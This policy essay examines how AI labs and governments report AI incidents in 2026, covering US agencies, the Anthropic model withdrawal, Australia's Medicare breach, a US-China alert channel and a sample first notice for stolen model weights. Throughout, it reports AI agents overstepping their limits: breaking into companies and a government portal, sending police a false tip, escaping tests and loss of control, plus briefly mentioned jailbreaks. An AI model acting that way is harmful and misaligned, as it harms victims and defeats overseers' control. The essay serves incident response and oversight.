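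The NSA, which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, opened its AI Security Center in 2023. The agency might learn from its own sources that a foreign state is running a stolen model, which the lab could not discover from its logs. But the lab can receive this information only if some of its staff have security clearances.

CAISI's test results would help most in the days after a theft, when defenders need to know what the stolen model can do, but the centre is in a weak position to provide them. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader. The Commerce Department hired one director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told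 the news agency that a White House office had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes, while others think a closer connection might bring the centre more money and attention. A closer connection might also speed up decisions in an emergency, but only if other agencies still trust the centre's results.

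The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It includes the FBI and is the department's main point of contact with the SI Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A lab's call to the FBI could reach the White House through it. But the task force exists mainly to coordinate investigations and prosecutions, and nothing in Bracewell's description suggests it runs an emergency desk.

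### How the JCDC playbook works

Concern that the US government was unprepared for AI emergencies predates the incidents of 2026. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing the weights of a powerful model, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The paper identified gaps and argued that the government should plan for such events as it does for terrorism and pandemics, without waiting to know exactly what form they will take or when they will happen.

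An executive order by President Biden required labs to tell the government about their largest training runs, how they protected their models' weights, and how the models did in certain safety tests. The order did not create an emergency line, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

Six days before that, CISA had published a playbook for reporting attacks that involve AI, which it had developed with the help of two tabletop exercises. The playbook works through the JCDC, which CISA set up in 2021 so that agencies and companies could plan for attacks and exchange warnings. As CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) explains, it is for companies that provide, develop or adopt AI, and sharing is voluntary. In outline, a report goes through six steps:

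1. Someone at the lab fills in a checklist covering what happened, how staff noticed, which AI systems are involved and what technical traces the attacker left.
2. The lab marks how far the information may travel. The marks come from the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that many security teams use. Red means only the people who receive it, amber means their organisations and any clients who need it, green means the wider community of defenders, and clear means anyone.
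3. The lab sends the report to CISA.
4. CISA's analysts check it and compare it with what they have from other companies and agencies.
5. CISA passes the useful parts to agencies, companies and foreign partners, within the limits of the marking. It can also contact organisations that look exposed, or publish an advisory.
6. In a serious case, CISA brings agencies and companies together to plan a joint response.

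A tired engineer may not think carefully enough about the marking. If the lab marks the thief's network addresses red because it fears publicity, for example, CISA can't pass them to the compute providers that could search for a running copy of the model. A lab could decide beforehand to mark network addresses green and anything about the model's design red.

The main legal protections come from the 2015 information-sharing law, which is due to expire on 11 December. When a lab shares information in the required way, the law protects its trade secrets, exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests and preserves the lab's legal privilege. It also limits regulators' use of that information to take action against the lab. These protections cover technical signs of an attack and defences against it, so an account of how the lab's managers handled the incident could fall outside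 them.

The playbook suits the theft of weights well but control incidents less well, because CISA wrote it for cybersecurity information. An engineer whose agent has broken into a company could reasonably use it, since the company has suffered an ordinary intrusion. But if the agent had instead sent the police a false tip, there would be no intrusion to report, and the engineer would have to look for another route.

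### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the government needed to reach a lab quickly, and there seems to have been no agreed procedure for that either. At 1 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, officials contacted Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw two newly released models, Mythos 5 and a version of it with more safeguards, Fable 5, or face federal licensing restrictions. The officials cited a threat to national security but gave no details. This account rests on one anonymous source who spoke to Axios. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) relays the Axios report.

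The Commerce Department's written order was narrower on paper. It required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. Blocking foreign connections wouldn't have been enough to comply, because many foreign nationals live in the US, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

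Anthropic disputed the order and said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak that did not work universally. It restored access on 30 June, 18 days after the call, once it reached an agreement with the government.

Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, calls the episode a "pickup game", in which the participants worked out the rules as they went. She blames complicated law, obstacles to sharing information and a lack of standard processes. In her view, the two sides had no shared facts to argue from.

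The government's actions can be defended. If officials believed that foreign hackers could use the jailbreak to attack American companies with Mythos 5, every hour of access added to the danger, and a slow procedure would have been worse than a clumsy phone call. Ninety minutes is also consistent with how fast some attacks now move.

The missing details matter more than the short deadline. Engineers who know which prompts defeat a safeguard can try to block them, or can remove one ability from the model and leave the rest running, but if they know only that there is a "national security threat", they have to turn everything off. That also cuts off customers who use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. According to Axios' source, Anthropic had completed pre-release testing with the government. So some federal staff knew these models well, and one of them could have been on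 the call.

The order also came within days of an executive order in which the government said it was not creating a licensing regime for AI models. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) describes the withdrawal as the most significant official intrusion into an AI company's operations so far. This may affect what labs report. A lab that finds a serious jailbreak in its newest model could lose the product within a day if it tells the government, but may lose nothing if it quietly repairs the flaw. Labs would find it easier to report such flaws if officials promised to share their evidence and consider narrower measures first.

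### A fusion centre for AI threats

Hersman proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, where government and labs would combine what they know about people trying to misuse AI. The labs would pass on reports of suspicious behaviour, with private details removed, and intelligence agencies would tell the labs how real attackers are trying to get hold of dangerous abilities. The centre would have its own secure computers and staff from both government and labs with high security clearances. It would also need protections for civil liberties.

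Hersman wants it to focus first on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies and agencies have many ways to exchange warnings about hacking, but they have no comparable routine for reporting a user who seems to be designing a pathogen. She cites a benchmark on which leading models had outperformed 94% of expert virologists by 2025, and acknowledges that it measures knowledge, not the ability to build a weapon. Other research groups have made similar proposals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, for example, wants the government to name one office as the federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks.

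Such a centre would have helped in June if it had let Anthropic's engineers see the evidence against their model the same afternoon. It would also help if someone stole a model's weights, because the lab and the intelligence agencies could compare the thief's methods with those of known groups.

An AI fusion centre would do less for the victims of 2026. A police department or a small software company has nobody with the clearance to read a secret warning, so someone would have to write an unclassified version, which takes time. Earlier fusion centres also have a discouraging record. American states and cities set up dozens of them after the attacks of September 2001 to share intelligence about terrorism. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee found that much of what they produced was poor, late or useless, and that some of it put civil liberties at risk. A centre for AI would start with better sources,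 since the labs hold records nobody else has, but it could fail in the same way if its staff measured success by the number of reports they wrote.

Hersman suggested building the centre into work that a presidential memorandum of 5 June had already ordered. The memorandum gave agencies 120 days to arrange partnerships with the private sector, a period that ended on 3 October if counted from the memorandum's date. The government doesn't appear to have set up such a centre. On 4 October it announced the SI Force.

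### The Accord and the SI Force

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. The Accord therefore covers xAI, which is outside the Frontier Model Forum, but not Amazon and Microsoft, which are members.

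Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four commitments by the Accord's signatories: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. None requires them to notify the government of an incident, so a company could keep all four commitments without reporting that its agent had broken into a bank.

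The SI Force is a group of officials with four leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering.

On 9 October, after Anthropic had disclosed the visa applications, the SI Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm, according to Hoefer. Its leaders added that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton later said officials had told Anthropic to help the organisations its models had affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. This instruction was unusually useful because it addressed the victims as well as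 the government's wish to be informed.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the SI Force assigned Michael to design the process. Stan reports that Michael's system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues, and that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Including jailbreaks could lead to a very large number of reports, since people find new ones all the time. Michael will need a threshold for reporting, and the severity scale that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November could provide one.

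Two days later, Clayton called incident reporting a central priority and said the SI Force was considering mandatory requirements, according to MeriTalk (2026). Labs had heard eight days earlier that they must disclose incidents, but the head of the task force was still describing a legal duty as a possibility.

The latest public information on Michael's work is from the 12 November meeting, where he spoke of progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, CNA reported. At the same meeting, the task force encouraged regulators not to punish companies hit by AI-driven attacks, according to Geller in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*.

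On 3 December, officials met the six signatories and set dates for the Accord. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will keep models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have their board committees meet. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives these dates but includes nothing about incident reporting. Better controls might help a lab detect an incident sooner, but its staff would still not know which government office to call.

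### Can the government punish a lab for keeping quiet?

No federal statute supports the 9 October statement, and a White House task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one. The table compares what federal bodies have asked of labs.

| Request | Legal force | Deadline for notifying the government | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC playbook, January 2025 | Voluntary | None | None |
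| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | None | None |
| SI Force statement, 9 October 2026 | No statute | "Immediately" | None specified |
| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, 16 October 2026 | Voluntary | None | None |
| Michael's process | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published |

The administration can hurt a company that stays silent. Emil Michael said in an interview that he would use export controls and other executive tools on labs that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The 12 June order, which restricted foreign access, gives an idea of how much such measures could hurt a lab. The administration has also embraced legal liability to enforce AI safety, though Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects fights over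 who pays.

Lawsuits and export controls are poor substitutes for a reporting rule. A lawsuit usually needs someone who suffered harm, and it may take years. Export controls could cut off a large part of a lab's business, which is far out of proportion to a report that came two days late, so officials would probably threaten them often and use them rarely. A lab can't tell from either tool whether it has an hour or a week to report, or whether the time runs from its first suspicion or from confirmation. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it, and the SI Force has published no deadline to measure that delay against.

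Labs may also hesitate because of who will read their reports. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can sue companies for unfair or deceptive conduct, and Crowell & Moring note that it and other regulators are investigating AI companies more aggressively. A frank first message to the SI Force might reach one of the officials most able to use it against the sender. Michael could reduce this problem by routing urgent reports to CISA, which already takes reports at all hours, and by stating in writing when other agencies may see them.

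Anthropic may soon be another lab bound by the SEC's disclosure rule, a federal requirement. It filed in October to sell shares to the public, and the rule would apply once it is listed. However, most of the incidents of 2026 were too small to matter to investors in a company of its size.

Congress could settle the question and is considering a bill called the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring compares with the Accord and the state laws. The SI Force's recommendations are due within 120 days, by 1 February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement, or by 12 February if it began when the task force adopted its charter.

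## How do warnings reach other countries?

Even if Michael's process works well, it will alert only the US government. Suppose the imagined thief runs the copied model on rented servers in Malaysia and uses it to attack a hospital in Brazil. The California lab needs the Malaysian authorities to seize the servers and the hospital to disconnect its machines. American officials can request these steps but can't order them.

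Most countries have a national team that responds to cyberattacks. But an engineer at an AI lab may not know which team to call, whether anyone there answers at night, or how to explain that an AI agent broke in without being told to. A foreign government may not know whom to contact at the lab, either. New York and Illinois will keep their lists of labs' contacts private.

OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach arrived in a public mailbox in the middle of the night in Canberra. A warning to a poorer country could easily go worse, since this one came from one of the richest labs and went to a friendly, English-speaking government with its own AI Safety Institute.

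### Britain, Australia and Singapore

Britain has closer working links with the labs than most countries. Like the US, it has arrangements to test models before their public release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. The AI Security Institute does the testing, so its staff probably know whom to ask at each lab. But the institute is a research body, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, handles serious cyberattacks.

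After the summer's disclosures, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called for real-time oversight of AI models and clear plans for responding to the unexpected. His remarks in *NCSC statement in response to recent incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations* did not include a way for labs to report an incident. The centre already warns British organisations about malicious activity on their networks, so it would be well placed to pass on a lab's warning. A lab that found its agent on a town council's server could give the centre the server's network address and let it find the owner.

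Australia is trying to write a procedure for these warnings. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help work out how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to a parliamentary committee, where Anthropic also appeared. By mid-October, OpenAI and the government were working on recommendations for formal reporting protocols, but they don't appear to have published any.

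On 10 November, Prime Minister Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026), by Stanciuc, reports that Australia will create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. But the recommendation on reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty to report yet and sets no start date.

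A deadline would have made OpenAI send its email sooner, but it wouldn't have shortened the nine days the news then took to reach the prime minister's office. The protocols therefore need a designated contact in Canberra as well as one at OpenAI. The government released the review's recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders can't tell how closely the review examined the nine-day delay. Services Australia, which received the email first, helped run the review.

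The review also asks for options for creating a "failure to prevent" offence. The threat of prosecution might make labs more careful with their agents, but it could also make their lawyers slower to approve a warning. If Australia creates the offence, it would help to count quick reporting in a lab's favour.

Singapore has asked AI companies for fast warnings but has not passed a law requiring them. On 13 October, K. Shanmugam, the minister in charge of national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could follow events in real time. Two days later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised to alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as the company was confident that an incident had occurred. He did not commit to a deadline in hours or days,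 and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

The weak point in the promise to Singapore is the word "confident". OpenAI attributed its delay of at least 29 days over Medicare to validating the facts, and a lab could take just as long and still say it had kept the promise. Lehane conceded that OpenAI should have been much faster with Australia. He also argued that some governments prefer a thorough analysis while others want to hear at once. That is probably true, but each government could tell the labs its preference now, and Singapore already has.

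Anthropic opened an office in Singapore on 14 October and signed an agreement with the government that covers incident response and technical exchanges on testing. This is a better start than a public promise because both sides now have a reason to name contacts. But no reporting deadline or list of reportable events appears to be public. The agreement also doesn't give Singapore priority access to unreleased models, which are often the ones labs are testing when an agent escapes.

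### What the EU may pass on

Labs that have signed the EU Code must report serious incidents to the European Commission, so the Commission may learn about an incident before the country where it happened does. Whether it can then tell that country depends on Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires officials to protect labs' confidential information and trade secrets.

The article allows the Commission and EU member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if a confidentiality agreement with the regulator's country protects the information adequately. Suppose a lab reports to Brussels that its agent has broken into a Japanese power company. The Commission could send the report to a Japanese regulator the same day if it had such an agreement with Japan. Otherwise, officials would have to negotiate one while the agent's route into the company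 stayed open.

No agreement of this kind for AI incident reports appears to be public. Even with one, the permission covers only regulators, so it would not extend to a power company. But the article preserves officials' existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings, so the Commission might be able to send a short warning without the lab's confidential details. A lab could make this much easier by marking the parts of its report that officials may share abroad.

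### The US–China channel

The idea of an emergency line for AI between Washington and Beijing is about three years old. President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister supported it at the two countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI, held in California, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Four people who attended the next talks, in Switzerland in 2024, told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. That November, the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

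American officials revived the idea in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The two sides left chip export controls out of it, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), also by Stanciuc. This was sensible, because the dispute over those controls had contributed to the failure of the 2024 talks.

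The White House announced an agreement on 25 September, after Xi's state visit, and Beijing confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both texts.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
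| Next round of talks | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |

The two texts are very short and differ only in vocabulary. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

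Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. They can get decisions from their presidents, which helps in setting up a channel. But a finance minister and a vice premier lack the expertise to interpret technical evidence such as server logs, and a tariff dispute could interrupt the talks. Paul Triolo, the China specialist who had criticised Coxon's claims about spies, told VOA that the channel would probably need its own technical staff (*US, China plan AI incident channel*).

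President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, but Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention the incident channel. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. This agreement could prevent some disasters, but it doesn't help a company with an American AI agent on its servers.

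The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the next round of US-China AI talks would be on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published a result, and there is no public sign that either has used the channel.

### Which incidents would justify a call?

Triolo thinks one likely trigger for a call would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese health portal instead of Australia's, the incident would have required a call under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

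The lower threshold seems better to start with. About four disclosed incidents a month reach outsiders, and only some of those would involve China. A few minor messages would show each side who answers and how fast. With the higher threshold, the first real call might come during a crisis, between officials who had never used the line.

The main benefit of a call is that it can explain an accident. A Chinese ministry that finds an intruder from an American network may assume that the US government sent it. Washington could say that a lab had lost control of an agent, but a spy agency caught intruding would give the same excuse. Exact times and network addresses would make the claim easier to check, while full transcripts might reveal what the lab's newest model can do. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect such information.

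The channel is much less useful when model weights are stolen. If investigators suspected the Chinese state, calling Beijing would reveal that they had discovered the theft. The channel might still help against criminals who ran a stolen model on servers in China, if Beijing also wanted to stop them.

### What if a government has nothing to pass on?

Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin argue in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that neither government can count on getting the facts from its own labs, and that this problem is more urgent than the hotline. In the US, no federal law requires labs to report. Triolo also thinks that both countries first need domestic rules requiring the major AI companies to report.

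The US government can't warn China about a break-in that an American lab hasn't noticed or has kept quiet. Labs sometimes volunteer the facts, as Anthropic did over the Georgia voter data, but an alert system shouldn't depend on their choosing to do so.

Governments could still use the channel to ask questions. After announcing its breach, Hugging Face waited four days to learn whose agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have asked Washington, and American officials could have phoned the handful of labs that could run such an operation. A lab might refuse to answer, but the request would at least make it search its logs. The channel is therefore worth staffing now, before Congress passes a reporting law.

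Misuse is harder for China to report because many of its leading models have published weights. Lee and Hedlin point out that developers can see far less of how people use, change and abuse a model after such a release. Anthropic found the GTG-1002 campaign in its own account records. A Chinese lab that wanted to warn victims would have no such records if the hackers were running its published model on their own computers.

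### China's emergency plans

China has done more than the US to include AI in its general disaster planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need monitoring and prevention. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. The list doesn't specify whom a lab should contact, but officials can use an emergency system that already assigns responsibilities and has handled epidemics and natural disasters.

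In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 issued more specific advice in an emergency-response guide for generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. The categories come from China's general standard for cybersecurity incidents, whose own four grades are especially major, major, relatively major and general.

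The guide follows the four phases of Chinese emergency law:

1. **Prevention and preparedness:** providers invest in their response before anything happens.
2. **Monitoring and early warning:** they watch what goes into and comes out of their models, preferably with automatic tools.
3. **Response and rescue:** they act quickly on an emergency.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction:** they assess how well they responded.

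Separate rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, set the firm deadlines. Under these rules, which took effect in November 2025, most companies have four hours to report a cybersecurity incident in the top three grades to the regulator's provincial office, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The provincial office then has an hour to report incidents in the top two grades to the national regulator. If a Chinese lab noticed a very serious theft of weights, the national regulator should therefore hear about it within about five hours, whereas California's law might never require a report.

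These rules suit a theft better than a control incident. The company whose network was damaged generally has the duty to report, so if a lab's agent broke into someone else's server, the victim might have to report it without knowing where the agent came from. The TC260 guide covers services, so it may not apply to an unreleased model being tested internally. Zhang and colleagues also find that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security, with less on preventing catastrophes. They recommend requiring labs to test for dangerous abilities and commit to safeguards in advance.

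A report that reaches Beijing on time still has to reach the officials who talk to the Americans. Lee and Hedlin say China's oversight of AI is scattered among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other agencies, while many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand a lab's logs. The internet regulator collects the incident reports, but He Lifeng leads the talks with Washington. The US has a similar split, since Emil Michael at the Pentagon is designing the system that will receive labs' reports and Bessent at the Treasury is setting up the channel to China.

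## How soon should a lab send its first warning, and what should it say?

Some governments want a lab to do a thorough analysis before contacting them, while others want to hear at once, as OpenAI's Chris Lehane remarked in Singapore. A lab can satisfy both by sending a short warning immediately and the analysis later, so the harder question is how sure it has to be before sending the warning.

### How sure does a lab need to be?

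If an early warning is wrong, the recipient wastes a night's work and may be slower to answer the next one. An early warning may also reach the attacker, or take engineers away from stopping the attack. But if the lab waits, the attacker keeps the victim's passwords for longer, and the victim may delete logs that would have shown what the attacker did.

A lab can use a simple rule to weigh the risk of a false alarm against the risk of a late warning. Let p be the chance that the suspicion is right, H the harm the lab would prevent by warning now instead of after more checks, and F the harm a false alarm would do. Warning now is better on average if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently if p is greater than F / (F + H).

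Suppose a false alarm would cost a hospital $5,000 in staff time, and a prompt warning would save it $500,000 if an agent is in its network. The lab should then call even if it sees only a 1% chance that the intrusion is real. If the warning would save only $20,000, the lab should call if the chance is at least 20%. These figures are illustrative, but the threshold is low whenever a false alarm costs much less than the harm a warning would prevent. OpenAI's promise to alert Singapore once it is "confident" implies a far higher threshold.

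Labs will tend to wait longer than this rule recommends, because a late warning does most of its harm to the victim, while a false one embarrasses the lab. The rule also depends on false alarms continuing to do little harm. If a lab calls about everything, recipients stop taking its calls seriously, and each false alarm does more damage than the last.

The risk of tipping off the attacker depends mostly on whom the lab tells. A phone call to a hospital's security desk is unlikely to reach the attacker, but a public post easily could. The distraction is also manageable if someone other than the incident commander fills in a form the lab prepared beforehand.

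### Proposals for the first notice

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed that labs notify a US government agency immediately after discovering an incident, and within 24 hours at the latest. Ortega, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, modelled this on the reporting rules in other dangerous industries. In the US, airlines must report an accident immediately, and laboratories have 24 hours to report that a genetically engineered organism has escaped containment. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours, depending on how serious the event is.

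The nuclear rule looks like the best model for AI labs, because a single 24-hour limit is too long when an agent is inside a hospital's network and rather short when a lab has only found a puzzling log entry. Ortega also wants named contacts at both the lab and the agency, with a phone line or inbox that someone monitors at all hours.

Under this proposal, each lab would write a "national security case" before releasing a model, which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would then count as an incident. For example, a lab might claim that its model can't meaningfully help someone without hacking expertise to intercept communications at critical infrastructure. If staff find such a user getting that help to attack an electricity substation, the claim is false, and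 the time limit for the lab's first warning begins.

The lab would therefore do much of the hard thinking in advance. Ortega contrasts this with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. If an on-call engineer learns that someone will use a model to help overload a water plant's computers, the engineer may not know whether that meets the definition, especially if no water expert is on duty.

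Ortega acknowledges that the scheme has a weakness, because a lab that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. The agency could review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims bring back some of the vagueness of the OECD's definition, and Ortega does not specify how strong the evidence against a claim has to be.

The proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would miss the theft of an unreleased one. Labs could write cases for internal use too, as Ortega notes, but they would also need to state their security assumptions. Many safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, run on the lab's own computers, so a thief can leave them out. If a lab stated in its case that the model was safe only behind those filters, a theft of the weights would immediately count as an incident, even if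 no one had been hurt.

In Ortega's proposal, the first notice would briefly describe what happened, its effects and what the lab has done so far. Arnold and Llerena would let the lab tell officials only that an incident had occurred if a fast report would hamper the response. The lab would then send the full report after resolving the incident or when officials asked for it. The full report would include whether any harm is continuing, what the lab still doesn't know, and how and when it plans to restart the model.

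A notice that says only that an incident has happened may be enough for a regulator, who mainly needs to know that more information is coming. A victim can't act without at least a server address or an account name, so would find such a notice nearly useless. The full report also needs a fixed deadline, because a lab could consider an incident unresolved for months.

Sometimes a lab doesn't know whom to warn. A government coordinator could collect reports from labs and pass the important ones to the agencies and companies that can act. Gold Eagle is meant to do the same for software flaws. If a lab's weights were stolen, the coordinator could warn hospitals and power companies the lab has never dealt with. It could also pass on test results showing that a new model has a dangerous ability, which would give defenders time to prepare before anyone misuses it.

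However, going through a coordinator adds a step where a warning can be delayed, as news of the Medicare breach was in Canberra. A lab that knows who the victim is should call them directly and send the coordinator a copy of the warning.

These proposals help only once someone at the lab decides there is an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in the industry's safety frameworks. They define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Their RAND report came out a year before the Hugging Face breach, and the lack of clear thresholds may help explain why OpenAI's staff let a hacking test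 continue after an alert in June 2026.

Somani and colleagues recommend that labs write escalation protocols and practise them regularly. They also found no agreement on the best warning signs of a loss of control, which makes these protocols hard to write. A lab can partly avoid this problem by choosing a trigger that staff can observe, such as an agent connecting to any system outside its test. The engineer on duty then doesn't have to judge whether the lab has lost control of a model.

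### A first notice for a suspected theft

In the imagined theft, the chief executive called the FBI at 03:30. Ten minutes later, the lab could follow up with this message, sent from outside its usual email system:

> **Suspected theft of AI model weights: notice 1, 03:40 UTC**
>
> At 02:10 UTC **we saw** an employee's account copying files from the storage that holds an unreleased AI model, and we cut the connection. About 15% of the model had left by then. We attach the network addresses that received it. **We don't know** who was using the account, whether they have the keys to decrypt the files, or whether they copied anything on earlier nights. **We now need you to** ask the company that runs the receiving server to preserve its contents, and to tell us if you recognise the addresses. Please don't contact the employee yet. **You can reach** [name], incident commander, or [name], deputy,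 on [number] at any hour. Please don't use our normal email, because the intruder may be reading it. **You may share** the addresses with other companies, but please keep the rest within the FBI. We will send the **next update** at 08:00 UTC, even if we have learned nothing new.

The lab reports that its logs show an employee's account copying files. It doesn't call the employee a thief or guess that a foreign state is responsible. A wrong guess in the first message can be hard to correct, particularly if the recipient has already acted on it. The lab also promises an update at a set time, so the FBI doesn't have to keep calling the commander for news.

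Other recipients should get different requests. The lab should ask its cloud provider to keep its network records and block the addresses, and ask other labs to search their logs for the same addresses. If one of the lab's agents had broken into a company, the lab would tell the company which passwords to change and which logs to keep.

The suspicious transfer might turn out to be a backup that nobody had announced. The lab should then immediately send a second notice to everyone who received the first, with "false alarm" in the opening line. If the theft is real, the later notices might develop as follows (the details are hypothetical):

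| | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly known | The same account copied another 30% of the model over the four previous nights | The thief has the decryption keys; the data went to a rented server in Malaysia | The thief got the password through a fake login page, and the employee wasn't involved |
| Still unknown | Whether the thief has the keys | Whether there are other copies | Who the thief works for; whether any copies survive |
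| What recipients should do | FBI: find out who rents the server. Other labs: search a full week of logs | Malaysian authorities: seize the server. Compute providers: look for uploads of this size | Other labs: check whether their staff have visited the fake page. Government: review the full report |
| Next update | Within 12 hours | Within two days | After any new finding, and at least monthly |

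The 24-hour notice raises the first notice's estimate of how much of the model the thief has to 45%, well above the quarter that the RAND team thought in 2024 might provide dangerous capabilities. If the lab had delayed its first warning by a day to get this figure right, the thief could have wiped the server. But if the lab never corrected the figure, the FBI would underestimate how serious the case is. Each notice should therefore list any earlier statements that have turned out to be wrong.

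By 72 hours, the lab should also be telling defenders what the stolen model can do. The 15-day notice is the first that can serve as a full report, with the cause, what the lab has changed since, and the dates of the theft, its detection and the first private notice. (The last two columns match the New York and California deadlines, though neither state's law would cover this theft.)

### Would legal protection make labs more candid?

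The first notice contains almost nothing about the lab's mistakes, so sending it carries little risk. The 15-day report is riskier, because a plaintiff could quote an engineer's admission that a colleague had ignored a warning. Arnold and Llerena add that, as long as reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. A safe harbour would reduce these risks for companies that report promptly and candidly.

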